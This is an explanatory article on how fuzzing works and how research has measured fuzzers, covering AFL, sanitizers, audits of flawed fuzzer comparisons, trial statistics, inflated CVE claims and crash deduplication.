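# How fuzzing research learned to measure automated bug finding, and what AI cyber tests took from it

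## What a fuzzer does and what counts as success

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by running it on a very large number of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for failures. The testing tool is called a fuzzer, and the software it tests is the target program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a range that extends beyond the program's expected inputs. For example, a fuzzer might give an image viewer files that are almost valid images, or nothing like images, because the developer may never have checked what happens then. Attackers use fuzzers to find flaws they can exploit, and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Cisco run them on their own products to find those flaws first.

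### Origins

The word "fuzzer" comes from Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin. One stormy night, a member of the group was working from home over a dial-up line, and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. He was surprised by how many standard programs crashed as a result. Miller, Fredriksen and So tested this systematically in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), which appeared in a journal in 1990. Their program, called fuzz, produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters. A script fed these to each Unix utility in turn, then checked for the memory dump that Unix leaves after a crash. They tested 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix, though not every utility on every version. On each system they tested at length, between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung, including the popular editors vi and emacs.

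Before Miller's group began its tests, Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of Unix, fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main command directory, according to a message from Douglas McIlroy that McVoy (2022) quoted on a Unix history mailing list. Many of the programs crashed, and nobody fixed them. Miller's group saved its inputs, traced most of the crashes to their causes and sent out fixes. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the exercise in 1995. *Fuzz Revisited* reported that every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, though failure rates were still significant.

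The 1990 study allowed three outcomes for a test: the program crashed, it hung, or it "succeeded", which meant only that it ended normally, since nobody checked whether the output was right. Most fuzzing still uses a similarly coarse definition of failure, which affects everything researchers later tried to measure.

### The loop

Purely random characters do not get far into a program that expects structured data, since an image reader rejects them at the first byte or two. Most later fuzzers therefore start from one or more seeds, which are input files that the user supplies, and make variants of them. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reduce the procedure to a short loop:

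1. Choose an input from a queue, which at the start holds only the seeds.
2. Mutate it, for example by flipping bits or deleting a block of bytes.
3. Run the target program on the result and record what happened.
4. If the run did something new, add the mutated input to the queue.
5. Repeat until the time runs out or the fuzzer meets some other goal.

The best-known implementation is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski wrote while at Google and first released in 2013. He formally announced it on a security mailing list the next year, in *(kind of) new tool* (Zalewski, 2014). AFL's mutations are simple. According to *Technical Details*, a description of the original design that the successor project AFL++ still hosts, AFL starts systematically by flipping bits in sequence, adding and subtracting small integers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the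 largest integer. After that, it stacks random changes on top of each other and splices files together.

A fuzzer's progress comes mostly from step 4, as Zalewski showed in a blog post, *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL, which has no built-in description of the JPEG format, a text file containing the word "hello" and pointed it at a program that reads JPEG images. The program rejected the file. An early mutation set the first byte to the value with which every JPEG starts. The program rejected this file too, with much the same message, but it ran slightly different internal code first, so AFL kept the file. From there AFL soon found the right second byte, which completed the header. After about six hours on an eight-core machine and several hundred million runs, the queue contained a valid image, a blank grey picture three pixels wide and 784 tall.

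The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy program from LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the manual for a fuzzer that comes with the Clang compiler. The program crashes only on input that begins with "HI!", and it checks the three characters one after another. A tool guessing three random bytes would need about 16.8 million attempts on average. A fuzzer that keeps each partial success can search for one byte at a time, among 256 values. In the manual's sample run, the last progress line before the crash is for input number 1,832.

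AFL's method only works when the program checks its input in small steps. Zalewski's counterexample was a program that compares a 14-character password in a single operation. A file with 13 characters right runs the same code as a file with none right, so AFL doesn't keep it, and there are roughly 5 × 10³³ combinations to try. A constant like this password is called a magic value. Fuzzing formats that depend on magic values requires a better seed than "hello" or a different kind of fuzzer.

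### Black, grey and white boxes

Researchers sort fuzzers by how much information they collect from each run. A black-box fuzzer, such as Miller's, records only the program's outward behaviour, which in practice means whether it crashed. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic. In the usual form, dynamic symbolic execution, it translates the checks along one run into equations over the input bytes and uses a solver to compute an input that takes a different branch. This can get past the 14-character password in one step, but the analysis is slow. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL collect a little information that is quick to gather, which leaves time for more runs. Klees and colleagues cite a 24-hour contest on one set of programs in which AFL found 68 bugs and the symbolic execution tool angr found 16. Manès and colleagues admit that the boundaries between these categories are not strict,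 and some tools alternate between grey-box and white-box phases.

The easily collected information is usually code coverage, a record of which parts of the program an input has executed. A compiler can divide a program into blocks, stretches of code that always run from start to end, and AFL records the jumps between blocks, called edges. Edges carry more information than blocks because they also reflect the order in which blocks run. Runs through A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same five blocks, but the first takes the edges AB, BC, CD and DE and the second takes AB, BD, DC and CE. AFL also counts roughly how often a run takes each edge, in ranges such as 4 to 7 or 32 to 127. It therefore treats a block running twice instead of once as new behaviour, but not a loop going round 48 times instead of 47. The record deliberately leaves out some detail. It fits in 64 kilobytes, and in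 a program with 50,000 branches about 30 percent of edges share a slot with another edge.

AFL++'s document describes a test of how much this feedback helps. The target program was GNU patch, which applies lists of changes to text files, and the seed was a dummy text file.

| What guided the fuzzer | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the seed alone) | 156 | 163 |
| Nothing (blind mutation, similar number of runs) | 228 | 265 |
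| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New edges and changed counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

AFL reached almost eight times as many blocks as blind mutation, but the tool's own author ran the test, and on only one program. A second experiment in the same document started from a valid patch file and left out the random mutations. In that experiment, AFL reached 1,452 blocks and blind mutation 1,101, an advantage of about a third. The seed may not explain all of the difference between the two results, because the mutations changed too. The apparent benefit of coverage feedback depends heavily on which experiment one reports.

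### Sanitizers and harnesses

A fuzzer also needs a way to tell that a run went wrong, which Manès and colleagues call the bug oracle. The simplest oracle is the operating system, which stops a program that touches memory it isn't allowed to access. But many memory errors don't trigger this. For example, a program that writes one byte too many may overwrite memory that isn't in use and keep running.

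Sanitizers are checks that a compiler adds to a program to turn such silent faults into crashes. The most widely used is AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues built at Google and described in *AddressSanitizer* (2012). It puts forbidden zones around every piece of memory that the program reserves, and for every eight bytes of memory it keeps one extra byte that records how many of the eight are safe to access. The added code checks that record before each read or write, and if the address is off limits, it stops the program and reports the fault. They measured an average slowdown of 73 percent and had already used the tool to find more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, gives the typical slowdown as a factor of two.

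AddressSanitizer can miss memory errors. If a program reserves 100 bytes and then writes to position 500, the write can skip past the forbidden zone and land in other valid memory, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. It also checks only for memory errors, so it doesn't detect when a program computes the wrong answer. Even so, two fuzzers that generate identical inputs can report different numbers of failures if only one tests a program built with a sanitizer.

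The harness is a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one part of the target program. Software libraries need one because they do not run on their own. In libFuzzer, the harness is a single function that takes an array of bytes and calls the library with it. The fuzzer may call this function millions of times. According to LLVM's manual, the function should be fast, handle any input, and behave the same way each time it receives the same input. It should also be narrow, so a library that reads several file formats should have a harness for each. Sometimes the library itself has to change. The PNG image format stores a checksum with each chunk of data, and a random mutation almost always makes the checksum wrong, so the manual recommends a special build with such obstacles switched off. Writing a good harness requires knowing the library, and a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that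 the harness never calls.

### Crashes, bugs and vulnerabilities

Suppose a program copies a name from a file into a 16-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory), but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. Any name longer than 16 bytes will run past the end of the buffer. More than 10²⁴ such names can be made from 17 lower-case letters alone, and a fuzzer may generate thousands of overlong names in a day.

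Each run that fails visibly is a crash. All of these crashes come from one bug, the missing length check, and adding a single line would stop them all. The bug is also a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to do harm, for instance by choosing a name whose extra bytes overwrite something important. Miller's group found a bug like this in cb, a tool that tidies the layout of C code, where a loop stored characters in an array without checking for its end. They pointed out that the Internet worm of 1988 had entered machines through the same kind of mistake.

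A fuzzer produces crashes, but people care about bugs or vulnerabilities, and it is hard to infer either from the other. A one-byte overflow may cause no crash, and many crashes have no security consequences, or none that anyone can establish quickly.

Even the word "bug" is hard to define. Klees and colleagues call the question of what makes a bug distinct subjective, and propose counting fixes as a practical answer. If two inputs both crash a program, and neither does after a developer applies one minimal fix, the two inputs reveal the same bug. This is sensible, but researchers testing a new fuzzer on current software usually don't have the fix, so they group crashes by rules of thumb, which can be badly wrong.

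### What a comparison needs

Someone who invents a fuzzer has to show that it improves on an existing one, the baseline. The baseline has often been AFL, which was used in 14 of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues audited in 2018. According to *Registered Report* (2022), a study of AFL's design, industry and academia had agreed over the previous five years on improving this one tool.

The comparison needs a set of target programs, and its result may not carry over to other kinds of program. A fuzzer that does well on image readers may have no advantage on a compiler. The comparison also needs a performance measure, ideally the number of distinct bugs, though crashes and code coverage are much easier to count. Both fuzzers need the same seeds because, as the experiments on GNU patch suggest, a method that does very well when it starts from nothing may add little when it starts from a good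 example. Both should also use the same harness and sanitizers.

The time limit can also change which fuzzer comes out ahead. Bugs tend to sit in particular regions of a program, so a fuzzer can find nothing for hours and then many bugs at once, and the fuzzer that is ahead at hour six may be behind at hour 24. The final total alone doesn't show this. Klees and colleagues give the example of one fuzzer that finds a crash every second for five seconds and another that finds all five in the last second. Their totals are equal, but the area under the curve of crashes over time is 12.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The area can mislead too, since it can be larger for a steady fuzzer that stops at five crashes than for one that finds ten at the very end. Klees and colleagues recommend plotting the whole run.

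Fuzzers make random choices, so the same fuzzer on the same program with the same seeds gives a different result each time. If researchers run two fuzzers once each, the difference between the results may be mostly chance. They need many trials of each fuzzer, where a trial is one run of one fuzzer on one target program for a fixed time, and a statistical test of whether the difference between the two groups is larger than chance would produce.

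### The missing denominator

A comparison can meet all of these conditions and still not show what share of a program's bugs each fuzzer missed, which is what a user of the software would most like to know. Nobody knows how many bugs an ordinary program contains. Suppose fuzzer A finds nine bugs in a program and fuzzer B finds six. If the program contains ten, A has missed 10 percent of them and B 40 percent. If it contains a thousand, both have missed more than 99 percent. The experiment would look the same in either case. Miller's group acknowledged this problem in their first paper: "We cannot even estimate how many bugs are still yet to be found".

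A result of zero is just as hard to interpret, because the fuzzer may be poor, it may have been unlucky, or there may have been little to find. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) use terms from logic to describe fuzzing as sound, because a crash generally does indicate a bug, but incomplete, because the absence of crashes does not show that a program has no bugs. They also argue that measures based on an unknown set of bugs make it impossible to compare fuzzers at all, which seems too strong. If fuzzer A reliably finds more bugs than fuzzer B in the same program, A is the better choice for that program, however many bugs it contains. But the counts don't show what share of the bugs each fuzzer misses, or which kinds both miss. Many fuzzers are derived from AFL and may share its blind spots. If none of them can guess the long magic value needed to reach a bug, that bug will be missing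 from every count.

To measure what share of bugs a fuzzer misses, researchers have to run it on programs with bugs that are already known, either because the researchers inserted them or because developers have since found and fixed them. Researchers can use that miss rate to estimate how the fuzzer would do on ordinary software only if the known bugs are about as hard to find as the unknown ones.

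## Audits of published fuzzer comparisons

Papers that propose a new fuzzer nearly always report that it beats older ones. In 2018 Klees and colleagues examined the experiments in 32 such papers and found that every evaluation lacked something important. They collected the papers by starting from ten influential ones and following citations in both directions. The 32 papers dated from 2012 to 2018, and 25 of them were from 2016 or later.

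The most basic problem was the number of trials. Seventeen of the 32 papers did not state it, and Klees and colleagues think, based on context, that each of these ran every fuzzer once. Of the 15 papers that reported several trials, 12 compared averages without showing how much the results varied, and the other three gave confidence intervals. None of the 32 used a statistical test to compare two fuzzers.

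Nineteen papers used seed files without properly describing them. Time limits ranged from an hour to weeks, usually with no reason given. The median paper tested seven real programs, with little overlap between papers. Four papers tested some of the same programs from binutils, a set of Unix tools, but they used three different versions of it.

A flawed experiment can still give the right answer, so Klees and colleagues tested whether these faults matter in practice. They reran one published comparison under many conditions, using more than 50,000 hours of processor time. It compared AFL, the baseline, with AFLFast, a 2016 modification that changes how much effort goes into each input in the queue. They tested both on three binutils programs (nm, objdump and cxxfilt), an image converter called gif2png and the video tool FFmpeg. Each trial lasted 24 hours, and most configurations had at least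 30 trials, compared with eight in the original evaluation.

They counted crashes that AFL classes as "unique", and they also found that this measure enormously overstates the number of bugs. Their figures are therefore much better evidence of how easily a comparison can change than of how many bugs either fuzzer finds.

### Chance, and how to test for it

When both fuzzers started from an empty file on FFmpeg, they found nearly the same number of crashes, with medians over 30 trials of 382.5 for AFL and 369.5 for AFLFast. But individual trials varied widely. AFL's best trial found about 550 crashes and AFLFast's worst found about 150, so a researcher who had only those two trials would conclude that AFL was far better.

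Comparing medians can also mislead. On gif2png, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but results varied so much between trials that this 30 percent difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even with 30 trials of each fuzzer.

Klees and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test for this. Suppose, as an invented example, that fuzzer A finds 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 bugs in five trials, and fuzzer B finds 2, 4, 4, 5 and 7. The means are 6.2 and 4.4, so A seems to find about 40 percent more bugs. Pairing every trial of A with every trial of B makes 25 pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which A found more bugs, with a tie counting as half. A's trial with 3 bugs found more than one of B's trials. The trial with 5 found more than three and tied with one, the trial with 6 found more than four, and the trials with 8 and 9 found more than all five. So U = 1 + 3.5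 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 18.5. If the two fuzzers were equally good, the expected U would be 12.5, half the number of pairs.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if the fuzzers don't really differ. In that case the labels A and B are arbitrary, and every way of dividing the ten results into two groups of five is equally likely. Of the 252 ways, 62 give a U at least as far from 12.5 as 18.5 is, so p is about 0.25. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05, so this one isn't, despite the gap between the means.

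Five trials may be too few to tell the fuzzers apart, so this result doesn't show that A and B are equally good. It helps to report an effect size as well, usually Vargha and Delaney's A12, which is U divided by the number of pairs (here, 18.5 / 25 = 0.74). A12 estimates the chance that a random trial of A beats a random trial of B, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 would mean no difference. With 20 trials of each fuzzer and the same A12, p would have been about 0.01.

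U depends only on the order of the results, so one unusual trial with a thousand crashes cannot dominate it as it could a mean. The more familiar t-test assumes that results follow a bell curve, and fuzzing results often don't.

### Seeds, time limits and programs

The choice of seed changed the comparison on some programs and hardly affected it on others. These are the median numbers of crashes after 24 hours:

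| Program | Fuzzer | Empty seed | One valid seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm | AFL | 448 | 23 |
| nm | AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| objdump | AFL | 6.5 | 5 |
| objdump | AFLFast | 29 | 6 |
| cxxfilt | AFL | 540.5 | 572.5 |
| cxxfilt | AFLFast | 1,400 | 1,364 |
| FFmpeg | AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg | AFLFast | 369.5 | 129 |
| FFmpeg | AFL without coverage feedback | 0 | 5,000 |

AFLFast's large lead on nm is extremely unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻¹³), but it appears only when both fuzzers start from an empty file, as they did in the original evaluation. When Klees and colleagues used a small compiled program as the seed, the medians were 23 and 24 (p = 0.83).

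On FFmpeg, AFL with coverage feedback switched off found no crashes from an empty file, but about 5,000 from one valid video. That was about 40 to 50 times as many as AFL and AFLFast found with feedback on. The 5,000 crashes may come from very few bugs, so this is weak evidence that blind mutation is better on FFmpeg. The results do show that a researcher could get almost any ranking of the three fuzzers by choosing the seed. Even the choice among valid seeds matters, because AFL and AFLFast each found around 100 crashes from a video that the researchers had generated and fewer than five from a sample on FFmpeg's website.

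The time limit could also reverse a result. In an experiment on nm with three sampled seed files, AFL had found no crashes in any trial after six hours, while AFLFast had found a median of 4. After 24 hours, the medians were 14 for AFL and 8 for AFLFast. (The paper's introduction swaps the two fuzzers.) Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who followed all the statistical advice but stopped at six hours would have reported the wrong winner for a 24-hour run. On gif2png, AFL's median was still zero after 13 hours but about 40 after 20 hours.

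AFLFast did better than AFL from an empty seed on nm, objdump and cxxfilt, the three programs in which the original evaluation had found crashes. On gif2png and FFmpeg, which other researchers had used, the two fuzzers did not differ significantly.

Klees and colleagues roughly confirmed the AFLFast results under the original conditions, but found that AFLFast's advantage did not hold for all seeds, time limits and programs. Their experiment shows that the omissions they found in the other papers are large enough to hide a wrong conclusion, but because it tested only one pair of fuzzers, it can't show how many of those papers reached one.

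### The recommendations of 2018

Klees and colleagues ended with five recommendations for anyone evaluating a fuzzer:

- Run multiple trials and use a statistical test to compare the results.
- Test a range of programs with known bugs.
- Measure performance by the known bugs found, and use code coverage only as a secondary measure.
- Try several kinds of seed, including the empty file, and document them.
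- Run each trial for at least 24 hours or justify a shorter time, and plot performance over time.

Klees and colleagues recommended the empty file even though only two of the 32 papers had used one. They argued that any program that reads files can be given an empty one, and that using it removes a choice researchers might otherwise make in their own favour.

They also called for a shared set of test programs and suggested that about 25 programs might be better than seven. They thought part of the set should change regularly so that researchers could not tune their fuzzers to it. They did not say how many trials are enough. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) later turned their statistical advice into a framework called SENF, which combines significance tests and effect sizes into a single ranking of many fuzzers.

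### How far researchers followed the advice

In an SoK paper (a security label for papers that systematise existing knowledge), Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) checked what had changed. They identified 289 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 at seven leading security and software engineering conferences and read a random sample of 150 in detail.

Researchers had largely accepted the advice on how long to run experiments. In 56 percent of the papers, at least one experiment ran for 24 hours, and only 27 percent used a run time below 23 hours. Researchers also reported the number of trials more often, with 21 of the 150 papers omitting it, compared with more than half of the 2018 sample. The samples differ somewhat, since the older one was smaller and included less prestigious venues, but a change that large is probably real.

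Statistical practice had improved less. Of the 150 papers, 63 percent used no statistical test and 73 percent gave no measure of uncertainty, such as a range around the median. Only 10 percent reported A12. More than half used fewer than ten trials in at least one experiment, and the most common numbers of trials were 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

Some papers used a statistical test with too few trials for any result to be significant. Suppose three trials of one fuzzer cover 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 branches, and three trials of another cover 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second fuzzer is clearly better, but the Mann-Whitney U test cannot find the difference significant. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these separate the groups completely, one in each direction. The smallest possible p is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, however large the gap. Four trials of each fuzzer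 can reach significance, but only if every trial of one beats every trial of the other, or very nearly. Schloegel and colleagues found 22 papers that used this test with five trials or fewer.

Half of the papers did not disclose which seed files they used, and eight gave different fuzzers different seeds, though three of those had a technical reason. Another eight divided computing resources unfairly. In four of these, the new fuzzer received the same running time as its rivals even though it could analyse the program or prepare its seeds beforehand.

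The choice of competitor also remained a problem. A fifth of the papers left out at least one relevant modern fuzzer, and four did not compare their tool with the fuzzer they had modified to make it. That comparison matters because unrelated fuzzers can differ in many ways besides the new idea. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) gives the programming language as an example. A new fuzzer may beat an unrelated one because the idea is good or only because its code is faster.

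Results were still hard to compare across papers because the 150 papers used 753 different target programs, 76 percent of which appeared in only one paper. Sixty-one percent of the papers used no standard benchmark. The most popular benchmark was LAVA-M, a set of programs with injected bugs that many researchers now consider unrealistic.

### Attempts to reproduce results

Schloegel and colleagues then tried to reproduce parts of eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any of them. They had chosen papers whose evaluations caught their attention as they read, so the eight are not a representative sample of fuzzing research.

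DARWIN, which won a distinguished paper award in 2023, uses an evolutionary algorithm to learn which mutations to apply. The original paper reported that it had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs in six-hour runs. In the 24-hour reproduction, it was clearly best on 4 of 18, although it still ranked above the fuzzers AFL and MOpt overall. Schloegel and colleagues then replaced the evolutionary algorithm with random choices that changed at regular intervals, and found no significant difference between this version and the original. DARWIN may well be a slightly better fuzzer than AFL, but this experiment showed no sign that the evolutionary algorithm is the reason.

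FuzzJIT, also from 2023, tests the compilers in web browsers' JavaScript engines. Its paper reported 16 to 33 percent more code coverage than the fuzzer Fuzzilli, depending on the engine. Schloegel and colleagues measured 2 to 12 percent less coverage than Fuzzilli. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli while FuzzJIT was built on a newer one, but could not confirm this because FuzzJIT's developers did not reply. An independent committee had already checked that FuzzJIT's published software was functional, evidently a much weaker check than repeating the experiment.

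The FishFuzz evaluation measured coverage in a way that favored FishFuzz. FishFuzz counted the code that AddressSanitizer adds to a program as part of the program, so it saved inputs that reached new parts of this added code. The other fuzzers discarded such inputs. The evaluation then measured every fuzzer's coverage on FishFuzz's version of the program, which included this code. On cxxfilt, FishFuzz led AFL++ by 8.44 percent. When Schloegel and colleagues used a standard version instead, the lead was 1.69 percent.

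An audit of the published files for PolyFuzz, which tests software written in several languages, found 58 seed files for PolyFuzz and 39 for a competitor on the same program. PolyFuzz's seeds covered 814 edges before fuzzing began, and the competitor's covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers said that all fuzzers had received the same seeds in the original experiment, but they had not kept the files, so nobody can check this claim.

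MemLock looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. When testing one program, MemLock's developers lowered the limit on the stack, a region of memory, which made such failures easier to cause. The paper does not mention this change. Schloegel and colleagues could reproduce the crashes on that program only with the lowered limit.

Several of these faults could not be seen from the paper alone and came to light because the developers had published their code, as was the case for 74 percent of the 289 papers. Two of the conferences had also offered a stricter check, in which reviewers reproduced a paper's results, but only 16 of the 57 eligible papers passed it.

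Audits in fields close to software fuzzing have found similar problems. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examined a tool that looks for faults in decision-making models. Contrary to the original results, a simpler version without coverage guidance did better in three of four cases, although the replication shows medians of only three runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of fuzzers for computer hardware, found that many studies name the processor design they tested but not the revision.

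### CVE numbers as evidence

Many fuzzing papers also list the new vulnerabilities their tool has found, usually by CVE number, an identifier from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Of the 150 papers, 59 included such a list, with 662 CVEs in total. A long list looks like proof that the fuzzer works on real software.

Schloegel and colleagues picked 35 of these papers at random and traced all 339 of their CVEs:

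| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers acknowledged the bug (and fixed it in all but two cases) | 145 | 43% |
| Details not yet public | 88 | 26% |
| Developers ignored the report | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid: rejected, disputed, duplicate or wrongly numbered | 37 | 11% |

The headline figure of 43 percent is a little unfair, because outsiders cannot tell how many of the 88 hidden entries are genuine. Developers acknowledged 58 percent of the 251 entries with a known outcome, which is still a poor rate for something that papers present as an achievement.

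The unfixed bugs are concentrated in papers that claimed many CVEs. In 18 of the 35 papers, developers had fixed every bug claimed, and these papers averaged fewer than four CVEs each, or 67 in total. The other 17 papers averaged 16 each, and developers had fixed only 76 of the 272 they claimed.

Researchers can often get a CVE number without the software maintainers' agreement. Six of the CVEs claimed in MemLock's paper refer to a single bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine, and its maintainers never acknowledged the bug. Fourteen of the ignored reports concerned projects that their developers had abandoned years earlier or that hardly anyone used. Maintainers also tend to ignore reports of faults with no plausible attacker, which one maintainer called "fuzzer fake CVEs". An example is a memory leak in a program that runs for a second and then exits.

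Reviewers usually can't catch this because authors hide the CVE numbers in submitted papers to stay anonymous. The paper on SoFi, another fuzzer for JavaScript engines, listed seven vulnerabilities in the engines of major browsers. The browsers' developers had rejected all seven reports, six of them before the paper's submission deadline.

Even a list of genuine CVEs doesn't show that a fuzzer is better than others, because the length of the list depends on how long the researchers ran the fuzzer, how many programs they tried and whether anyone had fuzzed those programs before. An ordinary fuzzer may find dozens of bugs in software that nobody has tested. Schloegel and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check whether other modern fuzzers find the same bugs in the same software. They also think that ideally only maintainers should request CVEs.

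Their other recommendations mostly tighten those of 2018. They ask for at least ten trials, published code and seeds, and a separate test of each new component, like the one they ran for DARWIN. They also warn about multiple comparisons. If a new fuzzer performs the same as five competitors, five independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 23 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. They recommend first testing whether the fuzzers differ at all, and only then looking for the pairs that differ.

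### How many trials are enough

*The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, a July 2026 paper by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, suggests that ten or even 20 trials may not be enough. They found nine experiments on FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers by code coverage, that were effectively the same. Each compared identical versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs between April and June 2021, with 20 trials planned for each combination of fuzzer and program.

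The fuzzers' rankings changed across the nine experiments on 21 of the 22 programs, which suggests that 20 trials were not enough to rank them reliably. In one case, the second-best fuzzer came ninth when the experiment was repeated. On the download tool curl, the fuzzer Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May and lost to it on 29 May.

Rankings exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they don't show how close the fuzzers are. On the re2 library, the average coverage of five leading fuzzers ranged from 3,512 to 3,530, a spread of half a percent. Their order is unlikely to be stable and wouldn't matter much to a user. But readers can't tell this from a paper that reports only the order or the winner.

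Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the number of trials, *n*, that each fuzzer needs:

*n* ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(*P* / (√2 × *CV*)) − ½)²

Here *P* is the new fuzzer's percentage improvement over the baseline, *CV* (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation of the baseline's results as a percentage of their mean, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With this many trials, a real improvement of size *P* has a 95 percent chance of producing a significant result. If *CV* is 5 percent, which is common for coverage, a 10 percent improvement needs about 10 trials, a 5 percent improvement about 27, a 2 percent improvement about 145, and a 1 percent improvement about 570.

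The Φ term estimates A12 for results that follow a bell curve. In the invented example above, where A12 was 0.74, the formula gives 1.80 / 0.24², or about 31 trials of each fuzzer instead of five.

When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 20 of the FuzzBench programs, 20 trials were enough to tell apart about 55 percent of the pairs of fuzzers. Another 30 percent needed more than 20, but pooling all nine experiments, which gave more than 100 trials per combination, was enough. For the remaining 15 percent, even that was too few. On every program, 20 trials were too few to tell apart at least one pair of AFL's descendants. This is awkward because developers often create a new fuzzer by modifying AFL and want to compare the two.

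Zhang and colleagues made AFL++ repeat the same random choices in every run, but the number of inputs it could run in 23 hours still varied greatly on many programs. AFL++ prioritizes inputs that run quickly, so a tiny delay in the computer can change which input it mutates next and cause the runs to diverge.

They recommend a small pilot experiment to find programs on which fuzzers differ clearly, followed by a larger one on those programs, instead of asking everyone to run hundreds of trials. This would save a lot of computing time, but it could also introduce a bias, since programs chosen because fuzzers differ on them will make the differences look more common than they are. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, approach the same problem by measuring how consistent a benchmark's outcome is. They found that when consistency is high, researchers can shorten the runs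 or use fewer programs with less effect on the outcome.

### Whether the differences matter

Addison Crump, who co-wrote the 2024 audit, has since decided that it asked the wrong questions. Crump (2025) argues in *What the hell are we doing?* that statistically significant results are "incredibly trivial" to get in fuzzing, and that researchers should find out what their fuzzer improves and why instead of trying to show that it is better in general.

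Crump's main example is a 2025 competition with two entrants, Kraken and HFuzz. Kraken combined existing fuzzers using a trick that practitioners already knew, while HFuzz combined technically advanced fuzzers from recent research papers. HFuzz scored higher on four programs and Kraken on three, but Kraken won, partly because a bug made HFuzz crash on another program. Both entrants' improvements were statistically significant, but Crump suspects that academic reviewers would accept HFuzz and reject Kraken because HFuzz's methods are more interesting. Two of the fuzzers in HFuzz came from papers with subtle evaluation errors. Correcting the errors at least halved the improvements, but they remained significant.

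This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that comparisons often can't reach statistical significance, because significance depends on both the size of the difference and the number of trials. A careless comparison can produce a large and highly significant difference for the wrong reason, as with FishFuzz's coverage measurements, while a careful comparison of two similar fuzzers may need hundreds of trials to detect a difference too small for any user to notice. The statistical test removes one source of error, but most of the faults that Schloegel and colleagues found in their eight reproductions were of other kinds.

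*A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) tested whether published improvements have added up, as they should have if they were as large and general as their papers suggest. It focused on AFL++, whose maintainers regularly add techniques from research. The experiments took 645,000 hours of processor time. Some techniques brought isolated gains, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled, and the same was true of two other fuzzers, LibAFL and Fuzzilli. A dissertation by Schiller (2026), another co-author of the 2024 audit, reports that performance sometimes got worse over six years of AFL++ versions. The two texts probably describe the same experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

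The review also surveyed 405 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2024 and found 60 that extended AFL or AFL++. The maintainers had adopted few of these extensions, mainly because their results could not be reproduced, they depended on complicated outside software, or they offered little practical benefit. The plateau may have occurred because the published gains were illusory, or because AFL++ already reaches most of the code that any fuzzer could reach in the programs tested, so even a good new idea would add little coverage.

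## Crash counts and the problem of duplicates

One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so a plain count of crashes would mostly measure how fast a fuzzer runs and how easily it can trigger its first few bugs again. Fuzzers and researchers therefore discard crashes that look like repeats and call the rest "unique". Of the 32 papers that Klees and colleagues audited, seven identified repeats with AFL's built-in rule, which compares code coverage, and seven used stack hashes, which compare the function calls that led to the crash. Only six used known bugs as their main measure.

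### Coverage profiles and stack hashes

AFL counts a crash as unique if the run took an edge that no earlier crash took, or skipped an edge that every earlier crash took. This rule is meant to tell bugs apart by the paths that lead to them, but one bug can lie on many paths. Klees and colleagues give the example of a program that takes one branch if its input starts with "a" and another if it doesn't, then calls the same faulty function either way. The first crash counts as unique because AFL has nothing to compare it with. The first crash through the other branch also counts, because it took a new edge, so AFL reports two unique crashes for one bug. Each extra branch before the faulty function can add another, so with ten independent yes-or-no branches, AFL could report up to 11.

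When a program crashes, its call stack lists the functions that were still running: the one that crashed, the one that called it, and so on back to the start of the program. A deduplication tool turns the top few entries, called frames, into a short fingerprint called a stack hash. Researchers often use three to five frames. Two crashes with the same hash count as one, even if the program took different branches inside those functions.

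The result depends on the number of frames. In another example from Klees and colleagues, a function called format corrupts a string and passes it to prepare, which passes it to output, where the program crashes. Two other functions, f and g, both call format. Suppose that a second faulty function, convert, also corrupts a string and passes it to prepare. The program now has two bugs, and it can crash in three ways:

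| Frames compared | format, called by f | format, called by g | convert | Bugs counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | output, prepare | output, prepare | output, prepare | 1 |
| 3 | output, prepare, format | output, prepare, format | output, prepare, convert | 2 |
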